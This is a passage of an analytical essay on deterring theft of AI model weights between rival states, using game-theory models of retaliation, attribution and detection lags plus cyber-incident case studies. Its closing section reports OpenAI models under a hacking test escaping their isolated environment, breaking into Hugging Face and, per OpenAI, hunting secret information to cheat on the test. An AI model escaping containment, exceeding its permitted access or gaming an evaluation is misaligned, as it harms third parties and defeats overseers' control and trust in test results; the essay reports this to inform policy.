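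| Alarms that trigger punishment | Chance if nobody stole | Chance if one state stole | Months of mutual theft needed | Share of months spent punishing when nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 73% | 2 | 22% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 38% | 2 | 3% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 13% | 6 | 0.7% |
| 10 or more | Under 0.01% | 3% | No length is enough | – |

A trigger of four alarms wastes more than a fifth of all months. A trigger of eight wastes very few, but it gives a thief an 87 per cent chance of avoiding punishment in any given month, so it works only if the thief fears six months of retaliation. With a trigger of ten, even permanent retaliation wouldn't deter theft. If the states have somewhat overestimated their rival's patience, a trigger of six is safer than eight.

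Wolitzky's lecture example uses the same payoffs, with b at 3c, and gives a limit on how well such arrangements can do. If both sides always behave alike, so that they cooperate together and punish together, neither can average more than

b − c − c × f/(g − f),

where f is the chance of a trigger if nobody cheated and g is the chance if one side did. Greater patience doesn't raise this limit once some cooperation is possible. Patient players can punish less often, but each punishment then costs them more. Only better evidence reduces the loss.

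Evidence that points to one side rather than the other can remove the loss altogether, because the suspected side can then pay the other a fixed sum. The sum must be at least c/(g − f) to deter cheating. Honest sides will sometimes be wrongly suspected and have to pay, but the money goes to the other side, and on average each receives as much as it pays. Mutual theft, by contrast, hurts both sides. The loss from punishing the innocent therefore comes partly from not knowing whom to suspect.

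### Forgiving single acts but counting them

A rule can also forgive individual hostile acts and respond only when there are too many. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) begins with the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches often refrained from attacking each other. Commanders ordered raids to restore fighting spirit. The soldiers on the other side usually couldn't tell a raid made under orders from a betrayal and were reluctant to resume restraint, but after some time they generally did.

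In their main example, two players decide each period whether to invest in a joint project. Both see every decision, but only the first player knows whether its own costs are currently low or high. When those costs are high, the two players' combined payoff is highest if neither invests. A failure to invest may therefore be an honest response to bad conditions, and the second player can infer from it that conditions will probably stay bad for a while. In one of the best arrangements, both players stop investing for a fixed number of periods and then start again. In another, the second player copies the first.

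The second player counts failures rather than punishing each one. If the count rises well above what changes in cost would plausibly produce, it starts a punishment phase. Without the count, the first player could blame high costs every time.

Suppose B's contractors steal against orders in 1 per cent of months, and A wants less than a 1 per cent chance of punishing B when B is innocent. Over five years A must tolerate three thefts, so B could steal in 5 per cent of months without exceeding the allowance. Over fifty years A must tolerate twelve, which is only 2 per cent of months. Counting over a longer period leaves B less room to steal deliberately, but few arrangements between rivals last fifty years. Counting thefts limits the exploitation that a lenient rule allows but does not end it.

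Escobar and Llanes assume that acts are visible and only the reasons for them are hidden. This suits implementation errors better than espionage in general, where A might miss half of B's thefts. In their model, even very patient players generally do worse than they would with full information, because the first player has to reveal its costs through its conduct. In related models, players avoid that loss if they can exchange messages before each decision.

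### Late and noisy evidence in the laboratory

In experiments, people cooperate most when they can respond immediately. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, let pairs of subjects switch freely between cooperation and defection over 60 seconds while seeing each other's choices in real time. In most versions of the game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. The game had no noise, so a quick response could not punish an innocent partner.

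Evdokimov and Rahman added noise and tested whether showing signals in batches would help. Their 248 subjects saw a public signal that was good three quarters of the time if both players cooperated and half the time otherwise. Some saw it continuously, and others saw it only at the end of each 15-second block of 100 periods. In theory, continuous signals limited the average payoff to 10 points a period out of a possible 15, while batches made more than 14.5 possible. In the experiment, subjects who saw the signal continuously and couldn't communicate cooperated about 56 per cent of the time, and batching lowered cooperation by 10 percentage points.

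Much of the difference appeared in the first move of each match. Once the researchers accounted for the players' first choices, the effect of delay was no longer statistically significant. Subjects seem to have started more cautiously when they knew feedback would be slow. Governments might make better use of batched reports than students who had 15 seconds to read them, but a real cartel also chose frequent reporting. The Joint Executive Committee, which controlled much of the railway freight in the late nineteenth-century United States, published its members' figures every week.

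Communication raised cooperation by 11 percentage points in the same experiment, although subjects could only send numbers to show how often they planned to cooperate and how they would respond to the signal. With communication and continuous signals, subjects earned more than the theoretical limit of 10 points. This supports telling a rival in advance what will trigger a response, which all the arrangements with fixed waits or thresholds require anyway.

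People also seem reluctant to end a punishment on schedule. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment designed partly to test Green and Porter's theory. The theory had some success, but the subjects' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than the temporary ones the theory is known for. If governments behave the same way, a punishment meant to last two months, triggered by a run of false alarms, may never end.

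Shared evidence can sometimes prove that somebody cheated. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) generated a public signal of each player's move that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one treatment, the two signals always matched if both players had made the same move, and were independent if they hadn't. Differing signals therefore proved that one player had cooperated and the other had defected, while two "defect" signals could be an error after both had cooperated. In theory, players could sustain full cooperation using these public signals, but not using independent ones.

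More than half of the subjects understood this and used it, mostly by defecting for good as soon as the signals differed. Although the better evidence helped them detect more cheating, cooperation was no higher than with independent signals, where subjects knew they could never be certain and let more apparent defections pass.

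## The case for retaliating only when the culprit is clear

Waiting helps A only if the later evidence identifies the thief. It may show only that somebody copied the weights, with a few signs pointing to B. A can then set a standard of proof and retaliate only if the evidence against B meets it. Baliga and colleagues study this choice in their 2020 model of deterrence, where one defender faces several possible attackers.

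### One defender and several suspects

The model has two stages. In the first, one attacker may get a chance to attack and decides whether to take it. An attack brings a gain x, which varies and is known only to the attacker. In the second stage, the defender sees a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the incident, such as the systems the intruder targeted, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal may suggest that nothing happened or point to a particular attacker, and it may be wrong. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

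An attack costs the defender K. Retaliating against the guilty party recovers part of that loss, y, perhaps because the reprisal stops an operation still under way or satisfies voters. Retaliating against an innocent party brings y − 1, because the model sets the cost of a mistaken reprisal at 1. If the defender believes with probability β that X is guilty, retaliating against X is worth y − (1 − β) on average. The defender therefore retaliates only if

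β > 1 − y.

The standard of proof thus follows from the payoffs. If y is 0.3, the defender has to be more than 70 per cent sure.

A potential attacker, X, loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, whether or not it is guilty. Retaliation that X would face anyway does not deter it, so X compares its gain from attacking, x, with the amount by which attacking raises its chance of facing retaliation. If that chance is 5 per cent when X does nothing and 65 per cent when it attacks, X attacks only when x is above 0.6.

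### How one attacker's aggression shelters the others

The defender's belief about who attacked depends on the signal and on how often each suspect attacks. Suppose that X and Y are the only suspects, that they never attack in the same period, and that every attack produces a signal, which points to the right attacker in 80 per cent of cases. If each attacks in 100 of 1,000 periods, the signal points to X after 80 of X's attacks and 20 of Y's. A defender who sees a signal pointing to X can then be 80 per cent sure that X attacked. If Y attacks in 300 periods instead, the signal points to X after 60 of Y's attacks, and the defender can be only 57 per cent sure.

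| X's attack rate | Y's attack rate | Confidence when the signal names X | Confidence when the signal names Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 30% | 57% | 92% |
| 17.5% | 30% | 70% | 87% |

A defender that requires 70 per cent confidence stops punishing X in the second row, although X's behaviour has not changed and the forensic evidence is as good as before. X can now attack without fear of retaliation, so it attacks more. Once its rate reaches 17.5 per cent, the defender is again confident enough to punish it. X's extra attacks also make signals naming Y less reliable, which in turn gives Y some protection from retaliation.

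Baliga and colleagues prove that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on relative attack rates. If X and Y both doubled their rates, the defender would suspect each of them as much as before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, whereas many economic models of crime waves have several.

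Attack rates also differ less than the attackers' motives would suggest. An inherently aggressive attacker attracts suspicion and so passes up small gains, while a less aggressive one can attack knowing that the other is more likely to be blamed. If the defender blamed every attack on the more aggressive party, the other could attack with impunity.

This means that restraint between A and B depends on outsiders. If criminals or third countries start stealing weights more often, A will be less sure that B was responsible for each ambiguous theft. B then has more reason to steal, even if nothing has changed between the two states.

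### When better evidence helps and when it backfires

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, because each remaining alarm is more likely to be real. Detecting more attacks also helps if the new evidence clearly identifies the attacker, or if the defender's ability to tell attackers apart stays the same.

The defender can also benefit from missing an attack that it would otherwise blame on the wrong party. In the second row of the table, Y attacks 30 per cent of the time, and a fifth of its attacks produce a signal pointing to X. If the defender missed those attacks, every signal pointing to X would be correct. It could then punish X again, and Y would face retaliation as often as before.

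Better detection backfires when the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks but correctly identifies the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, correctly identifies another third and mistakes the remaining third for Israeli ones. Iran is 76 per cent sure when a signal points to Israel and certain when one points to Saudi Arabia, so it retaliates in both cases. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half.

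Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they appear to come from Saudi Arabia. A signal pointing to Saudi Arabia is now right only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating against the Saudis, who begin to attack at every opportunity. Some of those attacks appear to come from Israel, which lowers Iran's confidence in signals pointing to Israel to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

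A defender can also lose by refining evidence that was already good enough. In another of their examples, the United States detects what looks like an attack from North Korean servers but could be a false alarm. It retaliates two thirds of the time, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When they don't find the code, North Korea now looks less likely to be responsible. The United States always retaliates when it finds the code but only a third of the time when it doesn't, and North Korea's attack rate rises to a third.

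In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga explains that a defender with better identification may "retaliate less on average". This does harm only because the attacker knows about the improvement. If the United States could keep its discovery secret, the extra accuracy could only help it. Intelligence services therefore have a reason to say little about what they can recognise, in addition to the risk that the rival will change its code.

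### Committing to a policy in advance

Retaliation cannot prevent an attack that has already happened, so a defender that decides case by case ignores how its policy affects whether attackers strike. If it can commit beforehand, through a published doctrine or standing orders to commanders, it does better to retaliate more after some signals than it would otherwise choose to. Baliga and colleagues show that every attacker then attacks no more often than before, and generally less.

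But the best policy is to retaliate more after clear signals and less after ambiguous ones. In one of their examples, the defender may see no sign of an attack, a middling signal or a strong one. The strong signal appears in half of attacks and a sixth of quiet periods, and the middling signal in a third of both. If the defender can't commit to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either of these signals. With commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the middling one.

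With commitment, attacking raises an attacker's chance of facing retaliation by 25 percentage points, compared with about 17 without it. Yet the committed defender punishes an innocent party in only 12.5 per cent of quiet periods, instead of 25. Retaliating after the middling signal deters nobody, because attacking doesn't make that signal more likely. Deterrence further weakens the case for acting on that signal, because when there are fewer attacks, a larger share of ambiguous alarms are false.

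By this reasoning, it would be a mistake to adopt Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for every attack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who is behind an attack, and outsiders could exploit such a rule. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recommend committing to retaliate more strongly after clearly attributable attacks and to hold back after ambiguous ones.

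The researchers also advise concentrating on the adversaries that are easiest to deter rather than the most aggressive ones. Extra retaliation is useful only if it changes an attacker's decision, and a rival that gains more from attacking than it could lose to any reprisal will attack anyway. The threat is more effective against a rival that is nearly indifferent about attacking, or one whose attacks are easy to recognise. The US Department of Defense's 2018 cyber strategy focused on China and Russia, which the researchers think was too narrow. They argue that if other countries were deterred, the most aggressive ones would have fewer attackers among whom to conceal their own attacks. The formal model supports this argument less firmly when the defender can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, because the defender may then adjust that policy in ways that offset the effect.

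A defender may also want to rule out mild responses. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to its arsenal always improves deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it. When the defender is unsure who attacked, it will be tempted to use the weaker weapon when it would otherwise have used the stronger one, and attackers will expect this. The model leaves out some harms of destructive weapons, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. Two states that answer theft only with theft have ruled out both stronger and weaker responses. This keeps reprisals recognisable, but it means A can't match its response to the strength of its evidence.

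### Choosing whom to impersonate

In a false-flag attack, one party disguises its attack as another's. Suppose X and Y again each attack 10 per cent of the time, but Y learns to make half of its attacks look like X's, instead of a fifth. When the signal points to X, the defender can now be only 62 per cent sure that X attacked, so it stops punishing X. Y has cut its chance of being identified when it attacks from 80 to 50 per cent, and has also made it safe for X to attack.

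Baliga and colleagues extend their model to ask whom an attacker would choose to imitate. Other things being equal, it prefers a party that attacks often, that is easy to mimic, and whose real attacks are easy to detect and identify. An easily recognised party can be easier to frame because, if signals pointing to it usually come from its real attacks, the defender is readier to believe the next one. To keep the analysis simple, only one attacker in the model can use disguises.

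The cyberattack that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, fits this account. American authorities attributed it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which they said had routed the attack through North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures and carried out other operations. Retaliating against North Korea would have punished the wrong country and left Russia free to do the same again.

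The disguise failed, at least with American officials. The attack illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a false flag becomes known only if somebody sees through it. Baliga and colleagues also suggest that fear of disguised attacks helps explain why Washington has been reluctant to retaliate over intrusions traced to China, in which case China's bad reputation gives it some protection.

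Attackers in the model want only to avoid retaliation and don't care whether anyone else suffers it. But a third party might want A and B to fight. As Baliga told Kellogg Insight, anybody hoping to start a war between the United States and China has "every reason" to make a hack look Chinese. Such an attacker benefits when the victim retaliates against the wrong country, as well as from avoiding retaliation itself, so the model probably understates the danger to two rivals with a common enemy.

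### When a victim should assign blame

Knowing who attacked may not be enough to justify a response. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (2017), Edwards, Furnas, Robert Axelrod and colleagues model a single attacker and a victim that decides whether to blame it. Blame can be a public accusation or a counterattack. Some attackers are vulnerable, meaning blame hurts them, and others are not. The victim may know which type it faces or have to guess.

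Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim g, while blaming an invulnerable one costs it C, perhaps in reputation or through further attacks. Doing nothing costs n, for instance because of public outcry. A victim that has to guess should assign blame only if the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n)/(g + C).

If C is 4, g is 2 and n is 1, the victim needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If outcry raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. Public anger can therefore push a government to act on evidence it would otherwise have found too weak. Edwards and colleagues see such pressure behind the American decision to blame Russia publicly for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would influence Moscow.

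A victim may also stay silent when it knows the culprit. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. In the model's terms, Israel was not vulnerable, and an accusation it could not back up would have made Syria look weak.

In this model, an invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's forensics are. Peace between two states that can attack each other therefore requires both to be vulnerable. Edwards and colleagues note that the United States has industrial secrets worth stealing, but some of the countries that steal them may have nothing comparable to take in return. Similarly, mutual restraint from stealing model weights can work between two leading AI developers, but a state with no valuable weights has little to fear from retaliation in kind.

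In the model, a victim seldom gains by improving its own ability to attribute attacks, because knowing more makes it more likely to retaliate but doesn't reduce the attacker's gain or increase the damage from a reprisal. But peace is more stable if both sides can attribute attacks well. A side that can't may expect to be attacked without being able to respond, and so strike first. This suggests that one side might benefit from helping its rival identify attacks by outsiders, even though its own attacks would then be easier to identify too.

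A rival that can't be sure who attacked it can instead hold someone responsible for controlling the attacker. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel said it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, accountable for every attack from there. Edwards and colleagues report that Hamas usually restrained Islamic Jihad afterwards. Similarly, A could hold B responsible for B's contractors, whatever their orders. But this works only if the accused can control the attacker, and B can't control a foreign gang that happens to use its servers.

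### Threats that nobody can verify

A firm policy deters more if attackers know what the defender can do. A state can test a missile publicly, but demonstrating a cyberweapon can weaken the threat because the other side may then fix the flaw the weapon exploits, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. Governments therefore make many claims about their cyber capabilities that nobody can verify.

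Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, ask whether a defender can deter attackers with unverifiable claims about its ability to retaliate. In the 2019 working-paper version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, the defender is either strong or weak and can claim to be either, and the claim doesn't directly affect its payoff. The defender can't always tell the truth in equilibrium, because a weak one would often do better to claim strength if attackers believed every claim. But claims can be partly informative if a strong defender always claims strength and a weak one sometimes does.

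In one numerical example, such claims reduce the chance of an attack from 77 to 72 per cent. The formulas show that the whole reduction comes from admissions of weakness. After a claim of strength, the defender retaliates whatever its evidence shows, so the attacker can expect a reprisal whether or not it attacks, and it attacks 87 per cent of the time. After an admission of weakness, the defender retaliates only if it sees signs of an attack, and the attacker attacks 41 per cent of the time.

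In another example, claims raise the chance of an attack from 26 to 73 per cent, yet leave the defender slightly better off because it punishes an innocent party less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to respond well. However, both examples assume that the defender gets false signs of an attack in 45 or 50 per cent of quiet periods, and that a strong defender's reprisal recovers 90 per cent of the loss from an attack. These assumptions fit stolen weights badly, since retaliation can't take back what the thief has copied.

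### Applying a standard of proof to two rivals

In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender never attacks first, an attacker never answers a reprisal, and the game ends after one response. The model therefore has no mutual restraint to preserve and no echo of repeated retaliation. Their own essay opens with an imaginary conflict that goes further. Iran steals American fighter-jet plans, and the United States blames China and retaliates against it. The model would end there, but in the essay China responds by attacking Washington's electricity grid, and the United States then fires missiles at a Chinese military facility.

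The model counts everything that follows a mistaken reprisal as a single fixed cost. Between two tit-for-tat players with b at 3c and δ at 0.9, a mistaken reprisal starts an echo in which A loses about 9c, nearly half the value of lasting peace. A loses just as much from a correct reprisal against an accidental theft, because it continues the echo, but in the model punishing the guilty always brings some benefit. The researchers also suggest that poor attribution could sometimes contain a conflict, because a state that can't tell who wrongly retaliated against it may not respond at all.

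The idea of a standard of proof still applies to repeated play. Suppose that a theft by either state leaves clear evidence half the time, ambiguous evidence 30 per cent of the time and none otherwise. Outsiders and mistakes also produce clear evidence against an innocent rival in 0.1 per cent of quiet months and ambiguous evidence in 2 per cent. The table compares three versions of tit-for-tat, with both states using the same one. As before, b is 3c and δ is 0.9.

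| When each state retaliates | Months in which each holds back | Thief's expected loss | Longest lag that still deters theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any evidence | 90% | 2.1c | 8 months |
| After any evidence, but forgiving 3 in 8 at random | 97% | 1.3c | 3 months |
| Only after clear evidence | 99.8% | 1.3c | 3 months |

Requiring clear evidence before retaliating deters theft about as well as random forgiveness does here, but leads to far fewer mistaken reprisals. A side that follows this rule forgives mainly when its rival is most likely to be innocent.

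A also has to commit to this rule, because the more the rule deters B, the less confident A can be in evidence against B. If B steals in only one month in 500, clear evidence against it is as likely to be false as true. If A insisted on being 70 per cent sure, it would then never retaliate, and B could steal freely once it realised this. The two states would do better to specify in advance what kind of evidence counts as clear than to judge the probability of guilt after each theft.

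B can also adapt to the rule by stealing in ways that leave only ambiguous traces, or by planting evidence that points to an outsider. Such thefts weaken deterrence as much as thefts that A never notices.

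## How late and how wrongly real intrusions are identified

Remedies that rely on evidence fail if the evidence comes too late or points to the wrong party. Some of the best regular figures on detection delays come from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. In the median case, the intruder had been inside the network for 14 days before anybody noticed, up from 11 days in 2024.

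### How long intruders stay hidden

Much of what Mandiant investigates is crime, and criminals often want their victims to know about the intrusion. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of it from the attacker, who wanted to be paid. The median time to detection was 122 days for cyber espionage, where intruders try to stay hidden. It was the same for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that lets intruders return to a network unnoticed, went undetected for an average of 393 days.

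The last two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very long intrusions raise an average more than a median. If intrusions come to light at a constant rate, a median of 122 days corresponds to an average of about 176. On that assumption, BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted a little over twice as long as espionage intrusions in general, rather than three times as long.

Across all cases, 52 per cent of victims found the first evidence themselves, compared with 43 per cent a year earlier. An outsider told another 34 per cent, and the attacker told the remaining 14 per cent. These figures combine ransomware with espionage, so they don't show how often an AI laboratory would notice a spy unaided. A state that hears of a theft from an outsider also has to consider the outsider's motives.

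Mandiant sells security services, and its figures come from its own cases, at organisations that knew they had a problem and could pay for help. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found. The best-hidden intrusions are the most likely to be missing, so the true delays are probably longer. When Google published its findings on BRICKSTORM in September 2025, it warned that companies might keep finding traces of it for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. However, Mandiant counts from the break-in, and a spy may need weeks to find anything worth copying, so the delay between a theft and its discovery can be shorter than the intruder's whole stay.

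### From discovery to accusation

After discovering an intrusion, the victim still has to work out who was responsible and decide whether to say so. The SolarWinds campaign shows how long each step can take. From March 2020, hackers distributed malicious code inside updates from SolarWinds, an American software company. FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the code in December 2020 while investigating an intrusion into its own network. American agencies said in January 2021 that the hackers were probably Russian. In April the White House formally accused Russia's foreign intelligence service and announced sanctions.

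Detection took about nine months, a tentative attribution one more, and the formal accusation another three. The victim would have met the ten-month limit that applies when b is 3c and δ is 0.9 if it had retaliated as soon as it found the code, but would have missed it by three months if it had waited for the formal accusation.

The BRICKSTORM intrusions took longer to identify. Mandiant began responding to them in March 2025, and Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) described them publicly in *Another BRICKSTORM* on 24 September. An intrusion of average length that was discovered in March would have begun around February 2024, nearly 20 months before that publication. Even then, Google attributed the campaign only to a group it calls UNC5221 and to related groups with suspected links to China. Other researchers had treated UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as the same group, but Google disagreed.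 In December 2025, American and Canadian agencies attributed BRICKSTORM to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state.

The intruders had made attribution difficult. Yoder and colleagues found no malware sample or control address at more than one victim, so investigators had little to connect the break-ins. The intruders also hid their location using commercial services and, apparently, a network of hacked home and office routers. At one organisation they installed a fresh copy of the backdoor after the investigation had begun, and set it to stay silent until a date months later. An intruder who can watch the investigation has some control over the detection lag.

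Long intrusions also outlast the victim's logs. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so they cannot see how an intrusion lasting nearly 400 days began (Kutscher, 2026, in *M-Trends 2026*). The victim may learn that somebody was in its network without learning what they took or when, and without a date, a fixed waiting period has no starting point. Mandiant adds that victims without proof may have to assume the worst and disclose it. That is prudent for a company with customers to warn, but a state that makes the same assumption may retaliate for a theft that never happened.

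The next table repeats the earlier calculation with these delays, using b = 3c and δ = 0.9. It assumes that thefts come to light at a constant rate matching each of Mandiant's figures, and that the victim always blames the right party. The four months in the last two columns are the time from discovery to formal accusation in the SolarWinds case.

| Time to discovery | Thief's expected loss if the reprisal comes in the month of discovery | Thief's expected loss if it comes four months later | Share of thefts that must come to light for the later reprisal to deter |
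|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 days | 2.6c | 1.7c | 58% |
| Median of 122 days | 1.8c | 1.2c | 86% |
| Average of 393 days | 1.2c | 0.8c | No share is enough |

A theft gains the thief c, so at the ordinary pace of espionage the threat still deters if the victim waits four months to respond, but only if victims eventually discover almost all thefts. With intrusions as well hidden as BRICKSTORM, it deters only if the victim responds almost immediately and finds at least 83 per cent of them. Victims can therefore wait for firmer evidence against clumsy thieves, but waiting greatly weakens the threat against skilled ones, who are also the most likely to leave the evidence unclear.

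These results depend heavily on δ. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.97 increases the thief's expected loss in the worst case, with a four-month wait, from 0.8c to 1.9c. The rival's patience therefore matters about as much as the victim's forensics, and is much harder for the victim to measure.

### The mistakes that came to light

No comparable figures exist for how often victims blame the wrong party, only a handful of well-known cases, and the remedies would have worked very differently from one case to another. Investigators at first attributed the 1998 Solar Sunrise intrusions to Iraq, but within about a month they reached the first of the teenagers responsible. A short wait would have prevented any reprisal against Iraq, and so would a rule that discounted the intrusions' route through Abu Dhabi. In the Democratic National Committee's false alarm of 2018, the truth emerged within days.

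Stuxnet is different because Iran attributed the damage to faulty parts and its own staff. Only better detection could have helped. Waiting, applying a standard of proof or forgiving some defections would have made no difference, because Iran had seen no defection and wasn't looking for an attacker.

Baliga and colleagues also count the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee as a misidentification, but the order of events suggests otherwise. They write that a lone Romanian hacker using the name Guccifer 2.0 got the blame at first, and that American authorities later identified Russian security agencies behind the name. But CrowdStrike, a security company working for the party, publicly blamed Russian intelligence on 14 June 2016. Guccifer 2.0, a persona created to cause misattribution, appeared and claimed sole credit the next day.

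The attempt may still have succeeded. The American government did not formally accuse Russia until October, nearly four months after CrowdStrike had, and in the meantime anyone who doubted CrowdStrike's accusation could point to another suspect. A false trail can make a reprisal politically harder even if it deceives no investigator. Attackers can also lay one by using somebody else's tools. Baliga and colleagues cite a US National Security Agency report that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

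Such cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. Baliga and colleagues chose them to illustrate kinds of mistakes, not as a sample of all attributions. More importantly, a mistaken attribution that nobody corrects looks the same as a correct one. When 2 in 100 accusations later prove mistaken, the true error rate is 2 per cent if every mistake comes to light, and 20 per cent if only one mistake in ten does.

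The rate of missed detection is also hard to calculate, because it is a share of all thefts and nobody knows how many there were. To calculate a misattribution rate, one would need to know the true culprit in every case that investigators consider closed. This does not mean that errors are common. Governments choosing a rule now should pick one that works over a wide range of error rates, because cases like these will not narrow the range much.

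### The 2015 pledge against commercial theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. The pledge is probably the nearest real precedent for mutual restraint over stolen AI weights, but it wasn't tit-for-tat. The United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies, and it threatened to respond to theft with sanctions rather than theft of its own.

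In June 2016 FireEye reported a steep decline in the successful break-ins it had detected by groups it believed were based in China. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it, though it may have helped to keep the numbers down. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces.

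A count of detected intrusions also can't show whether hackers are stealing less or hiding better. Suppose hackers break into 120 companies in a year and half of the victims notice, so 60 intrusions become known. If the known number later falls to 10, the hackers may have cut their break-ins to 20, or they may still be breaking into 120 companies while only one victim in twelve notices. Changing methods or handing the work to more careful operators would produce such a fall.

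Late discovery lowers the count of recent intrusions even when their actual number has not changed. If intrusions begin evenly through a year and come to light as quickly as those in Mandiant's espionage cases, victims know of only about 58 per cent of them when the year ends. At BRICKSTORM's pace, they know of about 35 per cent. A count made soon after a pledge will therefore show an apparent fall in the last few months, whether or not the other side is keeping its word.

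Later disclosures suggest that at least some intrusions were under way while the published count was falling. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks. They said the campaign had begun by 2014 and had continued after the pledge, and American officials accused China of breaking its promise.

The fall therefore probably reflected some real restraint, but less than the count implied. A better test would have been to wait several years and then sort all known intrusions by the date they began. If few had begun in 2015 and 2016, the case for restraint would be stronger. But that test takes too long to guide a government deciding whether to renew its own restraint, and it still omits intrusions that are never discovered.

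The pledge's wording also made violations hard to identify, because it prohibited theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary espionage. Network logs might show that hackers had copied a company's designs, but not whether the designs were for a competitor or a defence ministry. The United States could therefore detect an intrusion, correctly identify the culprit and still wrongly conclude that China had broken the agreement. An agreement on model weights would be easier to judge if it prohibited copying them for any purpose.

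### AI companies as victims and as culprits

When the victim is a company, its government may not learn of the theft at all. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

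OpenAI may have been right to attribute the theft to an outsider rather than a rival state, but nobody else could check. If it was wrong, the state responsible was not even investigated. The public learned of the theft at least 15 months after OpenAI discovered it, so a government that relied on newspapers would have had a detection lag of at least 15 months plus however long OpenAI took to notice the hacker.

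The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows that a victim can identify a thief and remain unsure of a state's role. Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems in May 2022, and Google discovered this about 19 months later, in December 2023. Prosecutors announced charges in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

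To convict Ding of espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government, but not that the government had asked for the files. A government that treated his acts as China's would be applying a rule that states are responsible for what individuals do, and China could reply that it had never employed him. Waiting for the verdict would have taken 44 months without settling whether China was responsible. If b = 3c, a reprisal that late deters only a rival whose monthly discount factor δ is about 0.975 or higher.

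In July 2026 the opposite mistake occurred, and the party responsible didn't know what it had done. Over a weekend, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out. The company used its own AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it would normally expect to take days.

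Despite this speed, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. It named no suspect, didn't know which model was driving the agents and reported the incident to the police. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own and contacted Hugging Face immediately, according to *Povestea celor 12 zile în care OpenAI a pierdut controlul*, an account of the incident in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea. Nobody else seems to have been publicly accused before then.

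The attack came from OpenAI's models, and no state ordered it. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit computer systems, and they had escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were looking for secret information to cheat on the test. In repeated-game terms, this looks like an implementation error. If Hugging Face had been a rival state's laboratory, waiting a week would have been better than guessing who was responsible, but only because OpenAI came forward.

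Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to treating the attack as the act of an AI. He told The Korea Times that people at OpenAI decided to switch off safeguards and that the system followed its instructions. His objection matters to a victim deciding how much to forgive, because a rival that takes risks with its own agents makes theft more likely even if it doesn't order one. Forgiving it completely would give it little reason to take more care.

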